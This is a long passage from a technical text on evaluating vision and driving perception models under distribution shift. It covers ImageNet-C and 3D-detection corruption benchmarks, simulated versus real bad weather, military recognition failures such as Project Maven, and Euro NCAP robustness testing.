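### Large pretrained models

Many newer vision models first learn from hundreds of millions of pictures or more, in some cases by matching them with text, and developers then adapt them to a task. This wider training should weaken some of the older shortcuts. In 2018, Beery and colleagues showed that a commercial recognition service correctly labelled a cow in a pasture. For two pictures of cows by the sea, its top five labels included "water" and "beach" but not "cow", though one picture did get "mammal". A model trained on many pictures of cows on beaches should rely less on grass. But if developers adapt that model using X-rays from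 two hospitals with very different rates of pneumonia, the hospital is again a useful shortcut.

Underspecification may become harder to notice, because copies adapted from one pretrained model share most of what they learned and may agree closely on a stress test despite sharing a serious weakness. Stored normalisation statistics matter less, because most of the large models are transformers. A vision-language model that chooses from a fixed list of captions can still be overconfident when none of them fits, because softmax divides 100% of the probability among them anyway.

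These are expectations based on how the models work, and recent field studies offer less direct evidence about them than about the older networks. In wildlife recognition, researchers still treat a change of region as an open problem. *WildIng* (2026) presents a model designed to handle such a change and tests it on pictures from the Serengeti and on pictures that Beery and colleagues collected in the American Southwest. The Serengeti set has 46 classes and the American one 16, so a drop in performance between them could reflect unfamiliar animals as well as unfamiliar scenery. The Serengeti pictures are also crops of single animals that an automatic detector found with a confidence above 0.7. This excludes the animals that were hardest to detect, so the test is easier than real use.

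### Two military cases

The military reports describe larger failures than most of the experiments, but with much weaker evidence. In late 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test of an experimental program for recognising missiles. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its own estimate of its accuracy was 90%.

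If both figures are means over the same detections, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 65 percentage points. But Simpson was speaking from memory or notes at an event, and the article gives no number of images, no definition of a correct answer and no written results. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles changed together, so nobody can tell from his account how much each contributed. A missile seen from above has a very different outline from one seen from the side, so the change was larger than the "subtle tweak" described in the article. Simpson blamed the training data, and the article notes that pictures of foreign missiles from many angles are much harder to obtain than pictures of pedestrians.

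The other case is Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone video. In the best-known figures, which come from Bloomberg, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven managed about 60%, falling to 30% in snow. York (2024) repeats these figures in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, a Kyiv Independent article that doesn't give the number of images or how many other objects Maven mistook for tanks.

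Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book about Maven, gave a fuller account in an interview with The Wire China. She said models that had become good enough in the desert fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green and the objects were different. In Ukraine, she said, they failed to recognise objects in snow and could not tell intact tanks from ones with their turrets blown off. Detection scores dropped to between 10% and 30%, then began to recover after the companies retrained their models on new pictures. Her account doesn't independently confirm the earlier figures, since she also wrote Bloomberg's magazine story about Maven.

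Outsiders have few ways to check any of this. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, notes that Maven has been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests for years and its budget is classified. Manson also says the team itself struggled to measure accuracy, partly because it had no figures for how well people did the same job. The models were also unreliable before they were moved to new settings. Kraus reports that more than half of the early detections in Somalia were wrong, so a later figure of 30% may be a smaller decline than it appears. In Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson describes how detections in Somalia flickered on and off because the software analyzed each video frame separately, which is a problem even without a change of setting.

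If performance recovered after retraining as Manson describes, the new pictures still contained enough information to find many of the vehicles, and the original models had not learned to use it. The recovery doesn't show whether the original models had relied on the colour of the desert, lacked examples of damaged tanks, or both.

### Why the size of a failure is hard to predict

Even an engineer who has read every weight in a network may not know how many pedestrians it will miss in fog, partly because small changes in confidence can have large effects near the detection threshold. If the threshold is 0.65, a detection whose confidence drops from 0.95 to 0.70 still reaches the planner, but one that drops from 0.70 to 0.64 is discarded. The same model in the same fog could therefore lose almost no detections on a street where most pedestrians are close and clear, but a large share of them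 on a street where most are distant.

It is also uncertain whether a changed input will make the network miss real objects or detect false ones. Fog weakens edges, which tends to hide real objects, while noise in the dark creates false edges and can produce false objects. On a foggy night both happen together, and their effects don't simply add up. Raising the camera's gain might restore a weakened edge to the strength of edges in the training data, or amplify the noise until it hides the edge. The outcome depends on the network's weights, the camera and the scene, and two networks with the same design and the same held-out score can respond differently, so engineers have to measure the effect by running the trained model on changed data.

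## Testing with simulated corruptions

Engineers can test how fog or a dead camera affects a trained model by simulating these conditions. They corrupt a labelled test set at several severities, run the model on it without retraining, and compare the scores with those on the clean data. The labels remain valid because the corruption doesn't change the scene itself. Since every corrupted frame has a clean version, any difference in score must come from the corruption. A drive through real fog doesn't allow this comparison, because the streets and traffic change along with the weather.

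### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

Most of these tests follow ImageNet-C, a benchmark for image classifiers that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) describe in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation images: three kinds of noise, four of blur, four of weather and light, and four digital changes such as JPEG compression. Each corruption has five levels of severity, which makes 75 corrupted versions of the validation set.

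Some corruptions are much harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012:

corruption error = (*E*₁ + *E*₂ + *E*₃ + *E*₄ + *E*₅) / (*A*₁ + *A*₂ + *A*₃ + *A*₄ + *A*₅)

Here *E*₁ to *E*₅ are the model's error rates at the five severities and *A*₁ to *A*₅ are AlexNet's. The mean corruption error is the average over all 15 corruptions, as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. A variant, the relative mean corruption error, first subtracts each model's error on clean images, so it compares how much the corruptions raise the two models' error rates.

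A model can improve on the main measure while losing more than its predecessor. In this invented example with one corruption, the figures are error rates in percent:

| | Clean | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average, corrupted | Rise from clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 | 55 | 65 | 75 | 85 | 95 | 75 | 35 |
| New model | 20 | 36 | 46 | 56 | 68 | 84 | 58 | 38 |

The new model's corruption error is 58/75, or 77, which looks like a large improvement. But its relative corruption error is 38/35, or 109, because corruption raises its error more than it raised the old model's. ResNet-50 had similar scores in the real test, with a mean corruption error of 76.7 and a relative one of 105.0. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that networks had become more accurate in general but hardly any more robust.

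For a car that has to drive in fog, the error rate in fog matters more than the rise from the clean error rate, and 58% is better than 75%. The rise is useful for showing how misleading the clean score is, but a small rise doesn't mean a model is good. A model that guesses at random is no less accurate in fog than on clean images. Choosing a model by its clean score can also mean picking one that does worse on corrupted images. DenseNet-121 made slightly more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images (25.6% against 23.9%) but had a lower mean corruption error, 73.4.

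### Benchmarks for driving

*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) extended the method from classifiers to object detectors and street scenes. Later benchmarks added lidar and sensor failures, but none of the four described here includes radar. Their detection scores are given below on a scale of 0 to 100, and most are the combined nuScenes score rather than average precision alone.

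In *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023) designed 27 corruptions, each with five severities, covering weather, sensor faults, motion, changes to objects, and misalignment between camera and lidar. They tested 24 detectors on corrupted KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo data and found motion corruptions the most harmful. The worst on nuScenes was an error in the software's correction for the car's own movement. It cut the score of BEVFusion, which combines cameras and lidar, from 71.4 to 36.8, and that of CenterPoint, which uses only lidar, from 67.3 to 27.7. Simulated snow lowered CenterPoint's score only slightly, to 64.9, but cut that of BEVFormer, a camera detector, from 51.7 to 15.6.

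In *Robo3D*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested 34 lidar models with eight corruptions, each at three severities. The corruptions were fog, snow, wet ground, motion blur, missing beams, crosstalk from other lidars, missing echoes from dark vehicles, and a change to a sparser lidar. Like ImageNet-C, Robo3D divides each model's error by a baseline model's. This makes models easier to compare, but it hides which corruption does the most harm, because the baseline scores 100 on all of them.

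Robo3D also shows that a robustness ranking may not hold on other data. With the baseline's error set at 100, the detector SECOND had slightly lower error on corrupted KITTI and nuScenes data (95.9 and 97.5) but much higher error on Waymo's (121.4). A model's error can also vary widely between types of corruption. GFNet, which labels each lidar point instead of drawing boxes, had an average error of 108.7 on data from Karlsruhe, but its error was 61.7 for motion blur and 198.9 for crosstalk.

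For cameras, Xie and colleagues built RoboBEV, the source of the fog and darkness results for PolarFormer and BEVerse. It covers 33 models, three of which also use lidar, and applies eight corruptions at three severities. Snow was the most damaging corruption for most of the camera detectors. In snow, DETR3D kept 45% of its score on clean images and BEVDepth only 21%. The benchmark also simulates hardware faults by disabling cameras or dropping individual frames at random. With two, four or five of the six cameras disabled, the camera detectors kept between 53% and 71% of their scores on average.

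Fusion models depended heavily on lidar. When Xie and colleagues deleted all lidar points outside a 90° sector in front of the car, BEVFusion's detection score fell from 71.4 to 33.4, and its average precision fell from 68.5 to 7.9. The detection score fell less because part of it rates the boxes around objects the detector did find, however few. Saying that BEVFusion kept 47% of its detection score would therefore badly understate the failure.

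Six of the 16 tests in *MSC-Bench* (Hao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) pair a camera fault with a lidar fault, and these pairs were generally the hardest for the six detectors. One detector, CMT, kept 72% of its score with dead cameras, 65% with fewer lidar beams and 48% with both. Multiplying the two separate shares gives 47%, so in this case the faults together did about as much damage as expected from their separate effects. *MSC-Bench* also tested four models that draw a map of lane dividers, crossings and road edges. Snow was by far the worst single corruption for these models, leaving them with 20% to 24% of their average precision.

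### Whether the clean ranking survives

Dong and colleagues report a strong correlation between clean accuracy and robustness. On KITTI, much of it comes from comparing different types of detector. For easily visible cars, the camera detectors had clean scores of 10 to 18, while the lidar and fusion detectors scored 88 to 92, and no corruption was likely to close that gap. Among detectors of similar quality, the order changes:

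| Test | Detector | Clean score | Average under corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboBEV, cameras | Sparse4D | 54.4 | 29.9 |
| | SOLOFusion | 53.8 | 34.7 |
| | DETR3D | 42.2 | 29.9 |
| MSC-Bench, cameras and lidar | IS-Fusion | 74.0 | 46.0 |
| | CMT | 72.9 | 49.0 |
| | BEVFusion | 71.4 | 39.2 |
| Dong's KITTI test, lidar, cars | PV-RCNN | 92.1 | 82.6 |
| | 3DSSD | 91.1 | 71.2 |
| | SECOND | 90.5 | 81.4 |

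(The averages for RoboBEV and MSC-Bench are the clean score multiplied by the share each detector kept.)

Sparse4D scores 12 points higher than DETR3D on clean data but loses that lead under simulated corruption. SOLOFusion, which scores almost the same as Sparse4D on clean data, stays well ahead. Clean-data scores can be used to rule out a very weak detector, but not to choose between two good ones.

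### How the results can mislead

Benchmark designers choose the severity levels, and a level may not match any plausible condition. The heaviest rain that Dong and colleagues applied to lidar was 7.29 mm/h, which is within the invented taxi service's limit of 10 mm/h. Their heaviest snowfall, also 7.29 mm/h, is close to the lightest in MSC-Bench, where snowfall ranges from 5 to 70 mm/h.

Some test settings are too harsh. To imitate a moving object, Dong and colleagues shift some of its lidar points by 0.2 to 0.6 metres. KITTI's lidar turns ten times a second, so its beams pass over a pedestrian 10 metres away in about a thousandth of a second. The pedestrian would have to move at 200 metres a second to smear by even 0.2 metres. In this test, PV-RCNN's score for pedestrians fell from 54.5 to 4.8. The simulated error in correcting for the car's own movement is also large, displacing a point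 50 metres away by roughly 1 to 5 metres. The finding that motion does the most harm may reflect these settings more than the hazards of driving. In MSC-Bench, motion blur moves lidar points by about 0.1 metres. It was one of the benchmark's mildest corruptions, and the detectors kept 82% to 88% of their scores.

A fusion model can also receive a camera image and a lidar scan that simulate different weather. Dong and colleagues calculate lidar fog from a physical coefficient, with visibilities from about 600 metres down to 50. For the camera, they use a graphics library's preset fog and add a grey layer that, unlike real fog, removes the same share of contrast at every distance. Their snow images are 30% darker at every severity, even when the lidar simulation contains only a light flurry. This darkening may explain part of the camera detectors' collapse. Hao and colleagues avoid some of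 this mismatch by deriving the fog in the images from the lidar settings. Even consistent fog may differ from real fog, and only tests in real weather can show whether it does.

Two benchmarks can give very different results for the same fault. RoboBEV and MSC-Bench both disable two, four or five cameras on nuScenes data, and both include a version of BEVFusion with a clean score of 71.4. The model kept 98% of that score in RoboBEV but 64% in MSC-Bench. It kept 95% even when Xie and colleagues blanked every camera. One possible reason for the gap is that the two teams represented a dead camera differently, for example as a black image or as missing data.

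Software errors can also skew the results of a simulated test. In MSC-Bench, BEVFusion kept 30.25% of its score with fewer lidar beams, and exactly the same percentage when dead cameras or lost frames were added. Losing cameras should matter more when the lidar is already impaired, so the identical results may come from a software error. Testers can catch such errors by saving some frames exactly as they enter the network and looking at them.

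Training a model on the same corruptions used to test it makes the results much less informative. When Xie and colleagues trained BEVFormer that way, its score in simulated snow rose from 18.6 to 38.1, with almost no change on clean data. Another detector that they trained on daytime pictures with added corruptions improved only from 8.5 to 12.5 on real night scenes. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the ImageNet-C corruptions and supply four extra ones for tuning models. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) also lists ImageNet-C̄, a test set whose corruptions look different from those in ImageNet-C. A model that does well on one set and badly on the other has probably learned the particular corruptions.

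Dong, Kong and Xie each used the name "nuScenes-C" for a different test set. *DepthFusion* (2025) reports an average loss of only 4.63 points on nuScenes-C for a detector that uses cameras and lidar. The paper's corruption categories match those in Dong's set, so its figure isn't comparable with a RoboBEV score.

Averages can also hide a near-complete failure in one condition. Among the four lidar detectors that Dong and colleagues compared on KITTI, PV-RCNN had the best average for pedestrians. It averaged 40.4 across the corruptions, compared with 54.5 on clean data, but scored only 0.7 in simulated fog. The average gives 19 corruptions equal weight, so even a score of zero in fog could lower it by no more than 2.9 points. Equal weights also ignore how often each condition occurs, so a score in which snow counts as much as low sun is of little use to a taxi service in Phoenix.

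The fog result looks suspicious. For the five severities to average 0.7, even the mildest must have scored below 3.5. At the mildest severity, visibility is about 600 metres and a pedestrian 20 metres away still returns 82% of the light. PV-RCNN handled cars well in the same fog, scoring 75.1 on the hardest examples compared with 82.5 on clean data. The cause might be a flaw in the simulation or an extreme weakness in the detectors, and an engineer would need to look at the individual frames to find out. Tests on cars alone would miss the problem, and *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026), which still uses these corruptions, reports its KITTI results only for cars.

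### Models that produce a path or an answer

End-to-end driving models turn sensor data directly into a planned path, and vision-language models can describe a scene or answer questions about it. Neither type necessarily produces bounding boxes that testers can score. For an end-to-end model, testers can compare the paths it plans from clean data with those it plans from corrupted data, then run it in a simulator where each decision affects what the car's sensors detect next. A path half a metre off may be harmless on an empty road but cause a collision beside a cyclist.

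These models also need to be tested with blank images. Suppose the right answer to "What should the car do?" is "keep going" in 80% of the test scenes. A vision-language model that always gives that answer will score 80% in clear air, in fog and with the lens covered, so it will appear perfectly robust. The same can happen with an end-to-end model on straight roads, where continuing at the current speed is usually right. A small drop in score under corruption is reassuring only if the model does much worse with blank images.

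### What to report instead

For a decision about deployment, testers should report the share of real objects that the detector finds at the confidence threshold the car will use. They should give it separately for each condition, class and range of distances, with severity in physical units. These invented results are for pedestrians 50 to 60 metres away:

| Visibility | Clear | 600 m | 300 m | 200 m | 100 m | 50 m |
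|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found | 94% | 93% | 90% | 71% | 22% | 0% |

The average over the five levels of fog is 55%, which is not representative of any single level. Performance starts to fall steeply between 300 and 200 metres of visibility, so a visibility limit of 200 metres is too lax for a car that needs 58 metres to stop. Testing only the mildest and harshest levels would miss where the drop starts, and more tests between 300 and 200 metres would locate it more precisely. Hao and colleagues found a similar threshold in MSC-Bench, where scores in fog were stable at visibilities of 300 and 150 metres and dropped sharply at 50.

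False detections need their own table, since a model could find more pedestrians in fog by reporting more of everything. The report should name the worst combination of condition and class, give its score next to any average, and list the corruptions the developers used in training. It should also give the number of objects the corruption erased entirely. If a test deletes every lidar point on a car, a lidar detector's failure to find the car is not evidence of a poor model.

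Scores for single frames don't measure how long a failure lasts. Hendrycks and Dietterich also made short sequences in which an image changes slightly from one frame to the next. When the change was in size, as with an approaching car, a ResNet-18 classifier switched its answer between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time. Tracking software can often fill in a one-frame gap, but mud on a lens hides the same part of the view until someone cleans it. Testers should therefore keep this kind of corruption in place throughout a clip and report the longest time a pedestrian goes undetected, since a car at 40 mph travels 18 metres every second.

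## Testing with real bad weather and in new places

Simulated fog is a useful test only if models that do badly in it also do badly in real fog. Checking this takes labelled recordings from real bad weather and a simulated version of the same conditions. In the most direct comparison for driving, the simulations were too easy for a camera and too hard for a lidar, although differences between the streets account for part of the mismatch.

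### Simulated and recorded weather compared

*S2R-Bench* contains 151 labelled clips of about 20 seconds each. Wang and colleagues divided the data into three sets: clear-weather recordings, recordings with real problems such as snow, fog and strong light, and clear-weather recordings that they corrupted with published simulators, including those of Dong and colleagues and Kong and colleagues. They trained detectors on the clear recordings alone and tested them on the other two sets. The table gives average precision for cars, and each range covers three simulators.

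| Condition | Camera, real | Camera, simulated | Lidar, real | Lidar, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light snow | 25.2 | 21.8 to 31.4 | 54.1 | 15.1 to 33.2 |
| Moderate snow | 9.1 | 15.4 to 22.4 | 58.2 | 18.6 to 33.2 |
| Fog | 7.9 | 22.7 to 30.6 | 37.6 | 24.4 |

Wang and colleagues call a simulation good if its score is within 30% of the real one. By that standard, all three simulators were good for the camera in light snow, but none were in moderate snow or fog. In real fog, the camera detector scored about a third of what it scored in the closest simulation. Every simulated lidar score was at least 35% too low.

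Differences between the streets probably explain much of the lidar mismatch. The lidar detector also scored 33.2 in the "strong light" version of Kong's simulator, which has no such corruption, so 33.2 is probably its score on unaltered clear-weather data. It scored 58.2 in real snow, probably because the cars on those streets were easier to detect, perhaps because they were closer. The snow itself cannot have raised the score. The radar results also suggest that the streets differed. One radar scored 44.1 in real moderate snow but only 9.0 in real fog, although fog droplets barely weaken a radar signal. Water on the radar's cover might also have lowered the fog score.

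Differences in distance alone can hide the effect of fog. Suppose a detector finds 95% of nearby cars and 60% of distant ones in clear air, and 85% and 40% in fog. If half the cars in the clear recordings are distant, it finds 77.5% overall. If only a tenth of the cars in the foggy recordings are distant, it finds 80.5%, so it appears to work better in fog. Reporting results separately for each range of distances removes this error, but differences between streets in traffic, parked cars and background can still distort the comparison.

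The preprint of *S2R-Bench* also contains some unreliable figures. It gives the same scores, to two decimal places, for detectors trained on clear data and tested with one simulator as for detectors trained on simulated data and tested with another. The scores match across three sensors and five conditions, so this is almost certainly a copying error. The camera probably scored 38.8 on unaltered data, so its low score in real fog is still a warning, but the exact size of the simulators' error is uncertain. Wang and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version in *Scientific Data* in December 2025.

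Pairing each simulated frame with its clean original avoids the problem of different streets. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) used such pairs to test detectors that look for drones. Every kind of bad weather lowered the detectors' scores, mainly through missed drones rather than false detections. Real weather never gives exact pairs, but recordings at a fixed site come close. Engineers could park cars and set up dummies at measured distances, record them on a clear day, and record them again in fog while measuring the visibility. They could then add simulated fog of the same visibility to the clear recording and run the detector on all three versions. Apart from the effect of changes in daylight, any difference between the detector's results in simulated and real fog would come mostly from the simulator. The site would cover only a few scenes, but it would show whether to trust the simulator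 on others.

### A new ImageNet test set

Classifiers can score much lower on a new test set even when it copies the original as closely as possible. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected 10,000 new photographs by following the procedure behind ImageNet's original validation set. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave the people who checked the labels the same instructions. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points for most of the classifiers they tested. The best one dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%.

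Chance was too small a factor to explain this, since with 10,000 photographs it shifts a score by about one point at most. Another possible cause was overfitting to the test set, because researchers had spent almost ten years choosing models by their scores on the same images. If that were the main cause, the newest models should have gained less on the new photographs than on the old ones. They gained slightly more:

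new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 (in percentage points)

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were a little harder. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate photographs, scores returned almost exactly to their original levels.

When a developer tests a car in a new city, a drop in score may come from the way the team picked and labelled the frames rather than from the city. To separate the two, the developer can collect a fresh test set at home with the same procedure and people it used in the new city. If the score is 80 on the old home set, 72 on the new home set and 65 in the new city, only seven of the 15 points lost are due to the city.

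### When familiar accuracy predicts accuracy elsewhere

The formula above is an example of a wider pattern. For *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. In many cases the points formed an almost straight line, whatever the model's design, size or training time. They used the probit scale, which stretches high accuracies so that a rise from 98% to 99% takes up more space on the plot than one from 58% to 59%. R², which is 1 for a perfect line, was 0.996 for the new ImageNet photographs, 0.984 for satellite images from later years and 0.990 for simulated fog on small pictures.

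Miller and colleagues offer a simplified explanation. In it, a model sorts objects into two classes by a measurement that varies randomly around a different average for each class. A shift multiplies the distance between the averages by *α* and the random spread by *γ*. On the probit scale, this multiplies every model's accuracy by about *α*/*γ*, so the models' accuracies before and after the shift fall on a straight line. If fog reduced the distance between the averages to 42% and left the spread unchanged, models with accuracies of 90%, 95% and 99% in clear air would drop to about 70%, 76% and 84%. The best model would stay the best, but its error rate would rise from 1% to about 16%.

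In some of the cases that matter most for deployment, a model's accuracy on familiar data does not reliably predict its accuracy on new data. Miller and colleagues trained models to recognise tumours in tissue samples from several hospitals, then tested them on samples from another hospital, which stained and scanned its slides differently. Models that were 95% accurate on familiar samples ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new ones. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the variation. Pretraining on ImageNet did not make the results more predictable, and heavily altering the training images reduced the variation but did not eliminate it.

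The pattern was also weak in wildlife photographs from new camera sites, where R² was 0.88 for pretrained models and 0.54 for models trained from scratch. Random noise added to each pixel separately gave an R² of 0.44. When the noise followed the natural variation between images, R² rose to 0.93, as the simplified explanation predicts.

Models that are more accurate on familiar data can even be less accurate elsewhere. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with many irrelevant features can be enough to cause this. To fit wrong labels exactly, a model has to use irrelevant details, and its predictions can go wrong when those details change. Driving datasets may well have both problems, since annotators make mistakes and backgrounds contain many irrelevant details.

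An engineer cannot tell in advance which pattern a new city will follow, and fitting a line requires results from several models there anyway. Testing the final model on a modest labelled sample from the city gives better evidence than a prediction from home scores. Recordings from one new city are weak evidence about the next, however many frames they contain, because all the frames show the same roads, signs and vehicles. Developers who plan to expand to many cities can hold out several whole cities from training and report the worst result along with the average.

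### Robustness to corruptions and to natural change

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 conditions to find out whether resistance to simulated corruptions carries over to natural changes. Since a more accurate model usually does better everywhere, they measured how far each model scored above the straight-line pattern. They call this distance effective robustness. By Recht and colleagues' formula, a model with 80% accuracy on the original photographs should reach about 68.6% on the new ones. If it reaches 71%, its effective robustness is 2.4 points.

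Among models with some special training, effective robustness to simulated corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on the new ImageNet photographs, which accounts for about 6% of the variation between models. No single corruption consistently predicted effective robustness on the new photographs either, though brightness changes and blur did better than most.

The new ImageNet photographs were ordinary pictures, not pictures of fog or snow, so this result doesn't test simulated weather, though it is often read as evidence against it. Taori and colleagues show that a model hardened against noise and blur is not necessarily robust in general. It may still handle real noise and blur better, and a simulated fog score may still predict performance in real fog. But a good corruption score is not evidence that a car will cope with a new city.

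Training on much more data was the only method that helped with several kinds of natural change, and the gains were small. The best model lost 7.5 points on the new ImageNet photographs, instead of the 8.6 expected from its accuracy. Another model, trained on 300 times as many images as ImageNet contains, did no better than expected.

These experiments are several years old. Many image models from 2025 and 2026 are trained on far larger collections and can classify pictures without training on the dataset used to test them. Miller and colleagues had already found that models used in this way follow a different line, with a smaller drop between old and new test sets. The old test sets are also less informative for such models. Recht and colleagues collected their photographs from the public website Flickr, so the photographs may be in the training data of models that use pictures from across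 the web. *Perception Encoder* (2025), which introduces a large image and video model, points out a bias in the usual version of ObjectNet, a popular robustness test with photographs of objects in varied scenes. That version keeps only the classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, so it favours models that are good at ImageNet's classes. High scores on these sets are therefore weak evidence that a new model will work in fog.

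### Driving data from real bad weather

Several research groups have recorded driving data in bad weather to test vision systems. Seeing Through Fog (2020) uses data from more than 10,000 km of driving in northern Europe with cameras, lidar, radar and a thermal camera. ACDC (2021) has 4,006 street images, divided almost equally between fog, rain, snow and night. K-Radar (2022) has about 35,000 frames from South Korea, including some in fog, rain and snow. It provides the radar's full measurements instead of a processed list of detections.

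Labelled data from real bad weather are still scarce. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, call the shortage of labelled fog data a significant bottleneck. Foggy Driving, an older test set that researchers still use, has 101 images, according to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*. Results from small test sets are uncertain. If a set contains 100 pedestrians and a detector finds 80 of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 87%. The range is wider still when neighbouring frames show the same person, as they often do.

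Labelling is harder than recording. Objects hidden by fog go unlabelled, like those without lidar or radar points in nuScenes, so the score covers only the easier ones, and this bias grows as the fog gets denser. Researchers have tried several ways around this:

- **Another sensor.** For *S2R-Bench*, Wang and colleagues drew boxes around objects in the lidar data, up to 100 metres away, and transferred them to the camera and radars. This works when darkness or glare has blinded only the camera. In dense fog the lidar may lose the same objects, and a radar that detects a car the lidar missed will then appear to report a false one.
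- **A clear picture of the same place.** Each ACDC image comes with one taken at roughly the same spot in good conditions, which helps annotators identify roads, kerbs and buildings. Cars and pedestrians have moved by then, so for those the annotators depend on neighbouring video frames. They also mark the regions where they remain unsure.
- **An automatic labeller.** *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) describes labels from SAM3, a large model that outlines objects in images. In the examples shown, SAM3 invented a vehicle in fog and assigned the wrong class to one in rain. If the test labels come from such a model, the score measures agreement with it, and objects that both models miss don't count as errors.

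A safer method is to put objects in place before the fog arrives and record their positions by satellite navigation. The labels then don't depend on anyone seeing the objects, but the scenes are staged.

Recent results on recorded weather vary widely by condition and by type of object. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) tested several camera detectors on ACDC after training them only on clear daytime scenes from another dataset. The figures are average precision, with boxes that overlap by at least 50% counting as matches:

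| | Fog and snow | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 77 to 84 | 56 to 65 |

Scores for pedestrians ranged from 46 to 58 in fog and snow, and from 31 to 42 in rain and at night. Darkness lowered scores more than fog or snow did.

These scores do not show that fog is a minor problem. A test image described only as "fog" could have a visibility of 50 metres or 500, so the results cannot be checked against the hypothetical taxi service's 200-metre limit. People and cars completely hidden by the fog may be missing from the labels. The detectors are also long-established types, so a large pretrained model could perform differently. The gap between the car and pedestrian scores is more informative because both come from the same images.

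*Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* shows that Co-DETR, a strong detector, missed every vehicle on an unlit highway. The researchers chose their example scenes for severity, so these show that complete failure is possible but not how common it is.

### Mixing real and virtual tests

Recordings cannot show what would have happened if the car had braked earlier, because the recorded scene does not respond to the car. Testing the whole system requires a setting that does. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares four: a full simulation, a real vehicle that receives simulated sensor data, a real vehicle with virtual obstacles inserted into its real sensor data, and an ordinary run in the real world. Using simulated sensor data in a real vehicle leaves out real sensor noise and changes in lighting. Inserting virtual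 obstacles into real sensor data keeps both and lets testers put a virtual pedestrian in front of a moving car without risk to anyone.

Virtual obstacles are less convincing in bad weather. To insert a pedestrian into an image of a rainy street, the software has to calculate how the rain and the drops on the lens would change the pedestrian's appearance. So although the background is real, the object that matters still depends on the same kind of simulation the test was supposed to replace.

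### Euro NCAP's robustness layers

On a proving ground, testers can use a real car, a physical target and a known distance between them. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, has long run its crash-avoidance tests this way, in favourable conditions. Its 2026 protocol adds what it calls robustness layers, which vary the standard tests to bring them closer to real traffic. Some vary the behaviour of the driver or the target, such as the target's speed or heading. Others test perception, for example with different types of target, light of only 1 lux, glare, clutter such as traffic signs, or bad weather.

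In *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, Perez, Aparicio and colleagues measured how some of these layers affect a car's sensors. Four of the five researchers work for IDIADA, a Spanish vehicle-testing company, and the fifth works for Euro NCAP. They fitted a saloon car with a production-grade camera with its own recognition software, and a long-range radar. A robot drove the car towards another vehicle, and satellite positioning gave the true distance between them to within 2 centimetres. For each range of distances, the researchers calculated how often each sensor reported the target and how large its errors in position and speed were.

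Poor light had by far the largest effect on the camera. At night, it detected the target less often and estimated distance and speed less accurately. It also lost detections at 100 to 150 metres when the target's heading changed. A taxi that stops within 58 metres may not need to detect objects that far away, but a car travelling at 70 mph takes about 150 metres to stop on a wet road.

The radar's measurements changed little, as expected of a sensor that emits its own signal. Its largest error was in the sideways position of a stationary car at an angle, possibly because the strongest reflection came from a different part of the car. It also made small distance errors in some tests with clutter or a different target speed.

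These results have several limits. The researchers counted a detection as correct if it was within 5 metres of the target or within 15% of the true distance, so a detection at 100 metres could be off by 15 metres. In most of the tests with a crossing car, neither sensor detected the target early enough for the researchers to judge the effect of the layers. The camera's field of view was only 52° wide, and the test car had no corner radars. The study tested only one sensor of each type, so it cannot show how much worse other models would perform at night.

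More importantly, Perez and colleagues left out the weather layers, because under the protocol these rely on data from public roads rather than proving-ground tests. They also left out changes in the target's appearance, because the sensors' software has learned to recognise real vehicles and people and may not recognise an altered dummy. They conclude that carmakers can mostly meet the new requirements by adjusting the software that decides when to brake, without buying more accurate sensors. Their data support this at most for the layers they tested, and they expect weather and appearance to have a significant effect.

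Public-road driving includes the dirt, spray and odd vehicles that a proving ground leaves out, but pedestrians rarely step in front of the car, even over hours of driving in rain. In the weather layer that Perez and colleagues describe, the test is whether the function remains available in rain, fog, dirt, ice or humidity. However, a braking system can be switched on and report no fault while its detector misses a pedestrian in a dark coat. Road data can show that the system stays on and seldom brakes without cause. To show that it would have braked for the pedestrian, the carmaker needs enough labelled recordings of people at known distances, or enough staged tests in real rain, to estimate how often the detector fails.

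## Estimating the failure rate before deployment

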